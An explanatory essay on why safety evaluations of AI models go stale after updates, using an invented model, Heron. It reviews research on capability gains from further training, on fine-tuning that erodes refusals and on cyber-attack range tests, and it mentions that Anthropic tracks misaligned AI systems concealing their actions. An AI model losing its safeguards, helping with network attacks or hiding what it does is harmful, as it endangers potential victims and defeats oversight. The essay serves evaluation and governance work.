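# Capability gains after an AI safety evaluation, and the triggers that require a new one

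## What does a safety evaluation cover, and how can a model change afterwards?

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a set of tests that estimate whether the model could help a person do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, or cause such harm on its own. Developers run most of these tests themselves before a release, and some also bring in outside testers. The results help companies decide whether to release a model and how strongly to safeguard it, and regulators increasingly use them as evidence of how a model behaves.

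A safety evaluation covers one version of a model at one time. A week later, the developer can train the model further, connect it to new tools or relax the limits on its use, and the version people then use may be more dangerous than the one that passed. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance to guard against this risk, that requires a new evaluation when it is met.

### One model, from first training to third update

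Heron is an invented model from an invented company, though its history is an ordinary one. It starts in January as a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine what the model writes in response to any input. During the first large training run, or pretraining, the company's computers adjust the weights again and again so that Heron gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. Every so often the engineers save a copy. Such a saved version of the weights is a checkpoint. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word "snapshot".)

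By May, Heron can continue almost any text fluently, but it makes a poor assistant. The company improves it through post-training, which means all training after the first large run. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, such as good answers to medical questions. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which Heron attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The company also uses post-training to teach Heron to refuse certain requests, so this stage adds both abilities and restraints.

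In June the company evaluates the checkpoint it hopes to release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm. For each one, they design a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous activity, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. They then try to get the model to do the task. If it can, the company responds, for example by delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk.

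The third step can take a lot of work because a model may fail a task under one prompt and complete it under another. Evaluators use prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation. They may also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, so that refusals do not hide an ability.

The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which it must apply stronger protections. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached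 this threshold, and it treats Opus 5 as having reached it. The safeguards for CB-1, meaning the measures that limit harm from the model's abilities, include automatic classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, controls on who gets exemptions from those classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights.

Heron's company decides that Heron has crossed a similar line, adds a filter on biology questions, and releases the model in July. It also publishes a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. The company updates Heron three times before the end of the year.

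| Month | What the company does | Checkpoint in use | Does the June evaluation cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Runs the full evaluation on the release candidate | A | Yes: this is the evaluated version |
| July | Releases Heron with a system card | A | Yes |
| September | Trains Heron further, by reinforcement learning on programming tasks | B | No |
| October | Adds web search and a tool for running code, and lets users choose longer reasoning | B | No |
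| December | Loosens the biology filter after complaints from researchers | B | No |

The evaluated version is checkpoint A with the tools and safeguards it had in June. By the end of December, nobody is using that version. The product is still called Heron, and its only system card is still the one from July.

Developers commonly update a model after its safety evaluation, though they often test the new version too. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while the July version stayed in use in Codex, its programming product, so one name covered two models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports new tests of the August version and assigns it the same risk levels as the July one. Safety results can also be published after the change. OpenAI altered ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares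 safety results with those of the August 2025 version, appeared on October 27. Updates also come quickly. OpenAI's running list of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, has two entries for October 2026 updates involving the same model, GPT-6 Luna.

A model can change while keeping the same name, which causes trouble for anyone who relies on a test of it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's GPT-4o changed but kept its generic label, and researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

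### What changes, and who changes it

Heron's three updates are technically quite different. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into a model layer (the weights), a system layer (prompts, filters, tools and other components around the weights) and a surface layer (differences between, say, a chatbot and the interface that programmers use). The paper points out that governance frameworks concentrate on the weights, while many changes happen in the system layer. Dividing the system layer further helps in judging danger.

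The most obvious change is to the model's weights. Heron's September training is meant to add ability, but developers also alter weights for other reasons. Quantization, for example, stores them at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run.

Tools and prompts can matter as much. Heron can describe an attack on a computer network when it can only write text, but it can attempt one if it has a tool for running code. The system prompt, standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's words, also changes the model's behaviour without any training.

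A model's performance can also change with the amount of computation it uses per answer. Recent models work through a problem at length before they reply, and the developer or the user can set how long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows performance as a curve across levels of this "reasoning effort" because a single score would hide the difference. For the August version, OpenAI measured dangerous capabilities at the highest effort. It ran its safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest effort, since most use happens there. The same update gave paying users a slider for effort, and the published mental-health scores do not cover its higher settings.

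Finally, safeguards can change while everything else stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organizations. A test result for "the model" would be ambiguous, so Anthropic states in each section which product it tested.

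People other than the developer can also change a model. Some companies sell a fine-tuning service that lets customers train a private variant of the model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's machines. The company can inspect that data and refuse it. It loses this control once it publishes the weights for download, because anyone with suitable computers can then fine-tune the model, including to remove its refusals, and the company cannot recall the copies. Evaluators of a model with published weights therefore have to anticipate such changes.

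What follows is mainly about changes made by the developer. These changes reach every user at once, and the developer has more computing power and data to put into them than almost any customer. It is also easier for a policy or law to require new tests from the developer than from anyone else.

### Three ways for the risk to rise

Heron's September training makes it better at programming, and perhaps at breaking into computers. An increase in what a model can do is the simplest way for its risk to rise.

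Risk can also rise because the safeguards weaken. The developer may weaken them deliberately, as with Heron's biology filter in December, or as a side effect of training for something else. OpenAI compared the August GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced for ordinary chats. The new model scored 54.0 on a demanding set of health questions for clinicians, up from 38.4, but did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm, by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during trials with real users, so the effect may be confined to the simulation, but a single capability score would not have shown it. OpenAI met a related problem with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to their system card, which the commentator thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted which high-risk requests the two models refuse after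 it saw a decline in their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

Finally, people can put the same model, with the same filters, to work somewhere riskier. Suppose a hospital moves Heron from drafting letters to managing the drug store, with its own login. One danger that Anthropic tracks is a misaligned system in a high-stakes setting. It applies when people rely heavily on a system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least moderate capacity to act on its own and conceal what it does. A company can bring about the first two conditions by changing how it uses the system, without training anything.

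### Real gains and late discoveries

If someone shows in December that Heron can do something dangerous that it failed to do in June, the September training may have created the ability, or checkpoint A may already have had it and the June evaluators missed it.

In a well-known case of the latter from 2024, the researchers of Project Naptime gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo better scaffolding, meaning software that supplies a model with tools and feeds the results back to it. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, the model had exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. With the new scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, since a model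 may fail only because the testers didn't draw out its ability. In its August document, OpenAI says it runs its capability tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound", but later calls the results a "lower bound" that additional prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding could exceed. The second description is safer to rely on.

The distinction between a real gain and a late discovery matters for triggers because a real gain usually follows from something the developer did on a known date, so a rule can require a new evaluation after that act. A late discovery can come from an outsider's new technique while the developer does nothing. Some cases are less clear. If Heron's company builds the outsider's scaffolding into its product, the product has gained an ability even though the model's weights have not changed.

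To tell the two apart, evaluators can run the new method on both the old and new checkpoints, if the company has kept the old one. Published comparisons often don't do this. In its July card, OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ from the figures in earlier cards. Readers therefore can't use the new table to tell how much has changed since the original evaluation.

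### What an evaluation result assumes

Heron's failure on the tests shows that it is safe to release only if further premises hold. Barnett and Thiergart name three for a model that already exists. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm. The proxy tasks must be good enough that a model that fails one could not succeed at the real task by another route. And the evaluators must have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

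How thoroughly evaluators must test a model's capabilities depends on the danger. For misuse, they only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could. The developer can help by giving them fine-tuning access and a version without safety training, while offering the public a monitored service. For a model that acts on its own, there is no human attacker to use as a benchmark, so evaluators would have to come close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart do not think anyone can currently justify a claim to have done so.

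For future models, which nobody can test yet, they count seven assumptions that are harder to defend. Developers look for precursor abilities, milder skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors do come first, if enough training computation separates the two to allow a test in between, and if someone tracks everything that improves a model, including more computation, better data and better training methods.

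Barnett and Thiergart do not discuss model updates as a separate case, but their two sets of assumptions also apply to updates. If Heron's company relies on the June result in July, it needs the first set. If it relies on the same result for the untested September checkpoint, it is making a forecast and also needs much of the second set. Some updates undo an assumption without changing the weights. For example, if the June evaluators could fine-tune Heron but the public could not, opening a public fine-tuning service removes part of the evaluators' advantage.

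Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. They argue from how evaluations work rather than from an experiment. The halt is a severe demand because, by their own account, several of the assumptions cannot be justified today. A developer could fairly object that it would stop most work on advanced models. But requiring developers to write down their assumptions is useful even to someone who rejects the halt, because people can then identify which later changes would invalidate them.

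*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats an evaluation as a chain of inferences. On this account, after a model update, a revised prompt or a new type of request, only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions have changed need to be re-examined. How much to retest should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is, and how broad a claim the original evaluation supported.

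A re-evaluation trigger turns that judgement into a rule that a company sets in advance, when it has no finished update waiting for release. If a specified condition is met, the company must run a new evaluation before work continues or soon after. For example, Heron could adopt this rule: "If we train the model further, we will repeat the biology and hacking tests before customers receive the new checkpoint." This trigger would have required new tests for the September update, but not for the code-running tool in October or the looser filter in December, because those two changes didn't involve any training.

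## What is the evidence that further training makes an evaluated model more dangerous?

Repeating a safety evaluation takes time and money, so a rule requiring one after further training should be based on evidence that such training matters. Heron's September training might have made it much better at breaking into computers or no better, and might or might not have weakened its refusals. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately. The evidence on ability consists of estimates from 2023 for a range of techniques and one recent comparison of two checkpoints of a leading model. Researchers have measured refusals in several hundred checkpoints, nearly all from models small enough to fine-tune on a single processor.

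### Improvements expressed as training computation

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a quiz about facts. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made such gains comparable by converting them into training computation, or compute. Larger training runs tend to produce better models, so an improvement can be measured by how much larger the original run would have had to be to match it. This measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is closely related to the "effective compute" used in some re-evaluation triggers.

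The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and record its score, p.
2. Apply the improvement to a model trained with the same compute and record the new score, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the original method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

The training runs should be "compute-optimal", meaning no smaller run could have reached the same score. A large model from a wasteful run is easy to beat, so the improvement looks bigger than it is.

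In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. They fine-tuned a copy of the model as a "verifier", which estimates how likely a proposed solution is to be correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one with the highest rating. With a verifier, the version with 6 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) beat a fine-tuned version with 175 billion. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the original training compute. However, each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

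Sometimes no larger model matched the improved score, so Davidson and colleagues had to interpolate. For example, a later kind of verifier, trained on human marks for each step of a solution instead of on the final answer alone, scored about 8 percentage points higher. In the same experiments, a 200-fold increase in compute had raised scores by 20 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8, though this estimate depends on a line through two data points.

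Some of the techniques they reviewed, such as better prompts, need no training. Those that do need it vary a great deal:

| Further training | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
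| Training a verifier to choose among 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on programming puzzles that the model wrote and a computer checked | Over 22 on a programming test | About 0.04% | Same |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | Same |
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | Same |

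"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews techniques applied to a model after its initial training, and estimates how much more training compute would have improved performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques for which this could be calculated were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

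The InstructGPT row shows how compute-equivalent gain can mislead. Its figure of 3,900 comes from human judges who compared the models' answers, and the training had optimized the model for that kind of judgement. Making the original model bigger did little to please the judges, so even a moderate improvement counted as equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. A high compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the new technique works very well, or only that extra pretraining does little to raise scores on the chosen test.

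Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. They relied on published results rather than running experiments, and the inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does well. The Toolformer estimate compares models from different families, which differ in more than compute. Each estimated gain applies only to models of the size used in the original experiment. For "chain of thought", which prompts a model to reason step by step, they first calculated a gain above 9 on many tests, then got much lower figures from another set of models. They place little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative when taken together.

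The figures are also from 2023, before reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, so a cost below 1% may no longer describe what they do to a frontier model (one of the most capable available). None of the gains in the table concerns a dangerous ability. The work does establish that a small amount of extra training can produce a large improvement in a narrow area. Such an improvement is harmless in school mathematics, but a similar one could be possible in hacking.

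Davidson and colleagues concluded that evaluators should test a model with the best enhancements available and add a "safety buffer", which means applying protections at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. An evaluator could do this by lowering the success rate that counts as passing a dangerous task. The buffer leaves room for the model to improve somewhat before the next evaluation without becoming dangerous. To choose the buffer's size, the developer needs some idea of how fast such improvements arrive.

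### An attempt to forecast the gains

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly new post-training techniques improve an existing model in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They were concerned about models whose weights had been published or stolen, because outsiders could apply each new technique to them for years. They listed techniques that appeared between May 2020 and October 2023, adjusted the gains to fit an imagined "average task", and guessed how well the techniques would combine.

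The last step matters most. Two techniques that each provide a tenfold gain won't provide a hundredfold gain together if they fix the same weakness. Lifland and colleagues grouped the techniques into five categories and ordered them by size of gain, from C₀, the largest, to C₄, the smallest. They then calculated the total as:

C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The parameter M accounts for overlap between the gains in the five categories. With M = 1 the gains multiply in full, and with M = 0 only the largest counts. The final estimate uses M = 0.6, a value chosen partly by intuition. The estimated gains for the five categories are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which combine to a total gain of about 45,000. Full multiplication would give about 860 million, while M = 0.3 would give about 1,200. The result therefore depends more on the guess about overlap than on the published experiments.

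With M = 0.6, the total grew about tenfold per year. Other values that Lifland and colleagues considered defensible gave growth of 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude per year, or roughly 4-fold to 40-fold. They ask readers not to take the central number too seriously, and they expect diminishing returns for any one model. They point out that it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

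By the end of the project, the researchers had come to doubt compute-equivalent gain as a measure, and they recommended that later researchers run experiments and report performance directly. The measure works better when one team controls all the training. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, for example, researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without particular algorithms and measured how much compute each algorithm saved. But those algorithms are used in a model's first training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a finished model is updated.

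### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A more direct approach is to give the same dangerous task to two checkpoints of one model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

The task, "The Last Ones", is a "cyber range", a simulated company network for the model to attack. It requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has around 20 machines, and the model must get through them to reach a protected database. A model that is good at isolated hacking puzzles can still fail here, because it has to carry out a long plan.

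AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. No model had completed the range before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The checkpoint could not complete a different range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment.

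AISI then received a newer checkpoint. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what leading models can do, even without a new release.

AISI does not explain how Anthropic had changed the model in between. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an "early" version from an internal checkpoint and a much stronger "April" version. Anthropic made the April version available on April 7 to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Epoch AI attributes AISI's later results to the April version. If that is right, the companies in the programme already had the stronger checkpoint when AISI published its results for the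 weaker one. Some other testers had also used the early version, and Epoch AI thinks this explains part of the public disagreement about how good Mythos Preview was.

The test conditions look similar. Both checkpoints attacked the same range, with ten attempts each and up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI mentions no change to the software around the model, but it doesn't state that everything else was identical. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither result shows that the model could break into a well-defended company.

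Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to measure the gain. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide 9 successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate between about 26% and 88%. To detect a real rise from 30% to 60% reliably, AISI would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint.

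Small counts can also change for other reasons. The Decoder reported 2 completions out of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on this range, while AISI's later post gives 3 out of 10 without explaining the difference. One completion is a third of the apparent gain between the Mythos checkpoints.

The Cooling Tower result strengthens the case somewhat. Epoch AI reports 0 successes in 10 attempts for all other models on that range. If the early Mythos checkpoint also failed all ten attempts, the difference between the checkpoints has a p-value of about 0.21. Combining the two ranges, with the checkpoints compared separately on each, lowers the p-value to about 0.07. A real improvement is therefore likely, but its size is still very uncertain.

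Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found that the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, which was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This suggests that the later checkpoint gained the equivalent of some months of ordinary progress. The intervals overlap, though, and the index is not independent confirmation because AISI's cyber ranges are among the tests that contributed most to the April score.

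Suppose Heron's company had found 3 successes in 10 in its June evaluation, and its threshold was 5 in 10. Given this uncertainty, the September checkpoint could be above or below the threshold, and the company could only find out by running more tests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model themselves to find out how dangerous attackers could make it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, whose weights it planned to publish.

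*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They compared it with open-weight models from other developers and with o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3. Compared with the other open-weight models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

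Even a company with plenty of computing power can try hard to make a model more dangerous and still leave it below the threshold of concern. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its test compared the fine-tuned model with rivals at one moment in 2025. A better fine-tuning method or new tools could change the result.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

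In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained each on two popular collections of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each collection and no safety-related questions. Each run passed through the data five times, and the researchers saved a checkpoint after every pass. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which vary details such as the order of the examples. Together with a side experiment, this produced 150 checkpoints.

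They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, covering 44 kinds of harm from insults to financial crime. A separate AI model judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score was the share of answers that did. Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every combination of model and data.

The scores were also unstable. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model might score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Repeating the test on the same checkpoint also changed the result, because models normally generate text with some randomness. The fine-tuned models varied more than the originals. A company that ran the test only once could therefore get a score that made its model look safer than it was.

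Fraser and colleagues investigated why refusals weakened by having the Llama model answer the training questions itself, then fine-tuning it on its own answers. The harmfulness score rose much less, and with the Dolly questions it fell after the first pass. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from new material and less from the fine-tuning process itself. That is a problem for developers, who usually update a model to train it on new material.

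A higher score doesn't always mean a more harmful answer. The researchers also measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. The Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average after fine-tuning, and some became extremely toxic. The Llama model also complied more often after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. In one case it complied by writing an essentially harmless text.

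### When the benchmark or the judge changes the conclusion

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), from the same Canadian research institute, complicated these findings. It argued that people fine-tune a model to make it better at a particular job, so researchers should use the training settings that a real user would choose for that purpose.

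Researchers fine-tuned four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Four of the five datasets had answers that a computer could check, such as school mathematics and yes-or-no reading questions, and the fifth was Alpaca. With four training settings and five passes through the data, this produced 400 checkpoints. The researchers tested the checkpoints on 1,840 unsafe requests from several benchmarks. One AI judge decided whether the model complied with each request, and another decided whether the answer was harmful.

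The models generally got better at their tasks. Their safety, as scored by the harmfulness judge, tended to worsen during the first two training passes and then recover. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had begun with a poor score, was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average. A user would probably keep the last checkpoint, since it was usually the best at the task.

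Some of the measured harm was a scoring error. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter began to answer everything that way. Replying "B" to a request for help with a crime is harmless, but the harmfulness judge marked many of these single-letter answers as unsafe, probably because they were unlike anything in its training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge was scoring a lack of ability as a lack of safety.

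The judges' scores also conflicted on ordinary answers. On the Alpaca models, where single-letter replies were not a problem, measuring compliance and measuring harm led to different conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning. The conclusions also depended on the choice of benchmark. Fraser and colleagues had measured compliance, so the two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. A model can refuse less often without giving dangerous answers more often, for example by explaining why a request is harmful instead of just declining it.

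If a developer uses a drop in a safety score to trigger a new evaluation, a single benchmark with one automatic judge could wrongly flag a model that answers "B", or miss one that has become dangerous in a way the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Differences between models and kinds of training

To find out how widespread the problem is, researchers have to apply one set of tests to many models. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested 16 combinations of model and training data. They fine-tuned four open models for a single pass on harmless material and averaged the refusal rates from seven benchmarks. The changes are in percentage points:

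| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Programming | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before. Training on mathematics reduced refusals only a little, while training on general instructions reduced them a lot. Training on programming barely changed the Qwen model's refusal rate but cut the smaller Llama model's from 78.1% to 13.6%. Someone who knew only that Heron's September update involved programming could not have predicted its effect on the model's refusals. Seth and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should measure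 the change in each checkpoint they deploy.

The benchmarks gave conflicting results here too. On the larger Llama model after medical training, one gave a refusal rate of 79.5% and another 22.1%. Because the researchers trained for only one pass, they measured the models at a stage when Vishnubhotla and colleagues had often seen safety decline before it recovered. Each figure also comes from a single run, which is a weakness because the choice of random seed mattered so much in the earlier experiments. The researchers work for a company, Lexsi Labs, and their paper presents its software for repairing this kind of damage, so they have an interest in finding it. A drop of 64.5 points still doesn't look like noise, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the smaller changes.

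Two case studies show that fine-tuning can make a model less safe in ways that some tests miss. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points, to 87.5%. On requests designed to bring out unlawful discrimination in lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model already did poorly on these lending requests before fine-tuning, and the test may have had only 24 of them, since all the lending percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth. The increase in discriminatory answers is still large. In the other case study, a medical assistant kept its score on a test of medical knowledge, but its refusal rate on one benchmark of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, which a company that checked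 only the new model's medical performance would have missed.

Safety losses are milder in the fine-tuned models that people have published. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public fine-tuned versions of two small models with 15 benchmarks. Eight fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, while four of Qwen3-1.7B scored on average 0.7 points higher than the original.

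The average for the Llama group includes an earlier version of the model, not just later ones. This version, from before Meta trained the model to follow instructions, has the largest deficit, 17.5 points. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points, and most of that comes from one model that lost 14.2. The sample was also not meant to represent typical updates, and it includes models that their makers had deliberately made unsafe.

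The Qwen average combines changes in opposite directions. A programming model's safety score fell by 13.5 points, while the score of a model trained to call other software rose by 18.5. But the second model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and its score for answering them fell by 29.7 points. A model that refuses almost every request will score well on a test made up entirely of dangerous ones, so evaluators also need to include harmless requests to tell whether safeguards have improved.

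Han and Takahashi also found that scores on general knowledge and reasoning fell by more than 9 points on average in both groups. Further training can teach a model a narrow skill at the expense of others, and some of these models had probably become less useful to an attacker even where they refused less often.

### From small open models to frontier models

It is uncertain how much of this applies to updates by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The refusal experiments mostly used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on a single type of material, and Fraser and colleagues deliberately left out examples that might have preserved safety. A large developer can include such examples in every update, test several candidates and discard those that have become worse. It also has far more data and computing power to improve the model's abilities. Its updates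 may therefore be less likely to weaken refusals by accident and more likely to increase dangerous skills.

There are few public measurements of whether further training makes an evaluated model more dangerous. One example is OpenAI's tests of the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which left the model's risk levels unchanged. The Mythos comparison became public because a government institute happened to receive two checkpoints and reported on both. Developers presumably run many such comparisons during training but rarely publish them, and they release some models without any system card.

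A developer could make a useful comparison with existing methods. It would give the evaluated checkpoint and the new one the same dangerous tasks, with the same tools and token budget, and make dozens of attempts at long tasks, since ten are too few. To measure refusals, it would use several benchmarks, include harmless requests and have people check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions. It would then publish both sets of results with their uncertainty and describe in general terms what the training between them was for. With a few dozen such comparisons, researchers could start to identify which kinds of update tend to make a frontier model more dangerous, and by how much.

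## Why does an agreement to evaluate a model not settle what happens next?

Suppose Heron's company had signed an agreement with an outside evaluator in June. The company promised to let the evaluator test the release candidate and to delay release until it had dealt with any serious danger. Both sides kept their promises, and Heron went on sale in July. In September the company trained Heron further on programming tasks and sent the new checkpoint to customers without telling the evaluator. The agreement covered only the June checkpoint, so the company did not break it.

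Economists call this kind of agreement an incomplete contract because it does not specify what must happen in every situation that can arise. A law or a company's own safety policy can be incomplete in the same way. Since the 1980s, economists have studied who gets to decide when a contract does not cover a situation, and how people behave beforehand if they expect the decision to go against them.

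### Who decides when the contract is silent

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the rights that a contract lists "specific rights" and all others "residual rights" of control. To them, owning something means holding the residual rights over it. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher later wants another print run and the contract doesn't mention one, the printer decides whether to do it, because it owns the press.

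Heron's company owns the weights, so it decides on any training the agreement doesn't cover. The evaluator has only the right to test one checkpoint in June.

The other side can try to renegotiate the terms after the contract has begun, but it may be in a weak position by then. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant signs a long contract for coal, but nobody can list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because the plant has already been built and bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. Economists call it hold-up when one side exploits what the other has already spent.

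If the plant's owners expect hold-up, they may build in a less convenient place. They could also buy the mine, which would give them the right to choose the coal. But the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for better ways of running it, since the new owners could take part of the gains. Moving control therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit.

This theory fits AI evaluation imperfectly. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides can see what the contract left out and will then reach a deal that is efficient for the two of them. Heron's evaluator may not know about the September training. The people whose computers a more capable Heron might help to attack also take no part in the negotiation, so a deal that suits the company and the evaluator can still be bad for everyone else.

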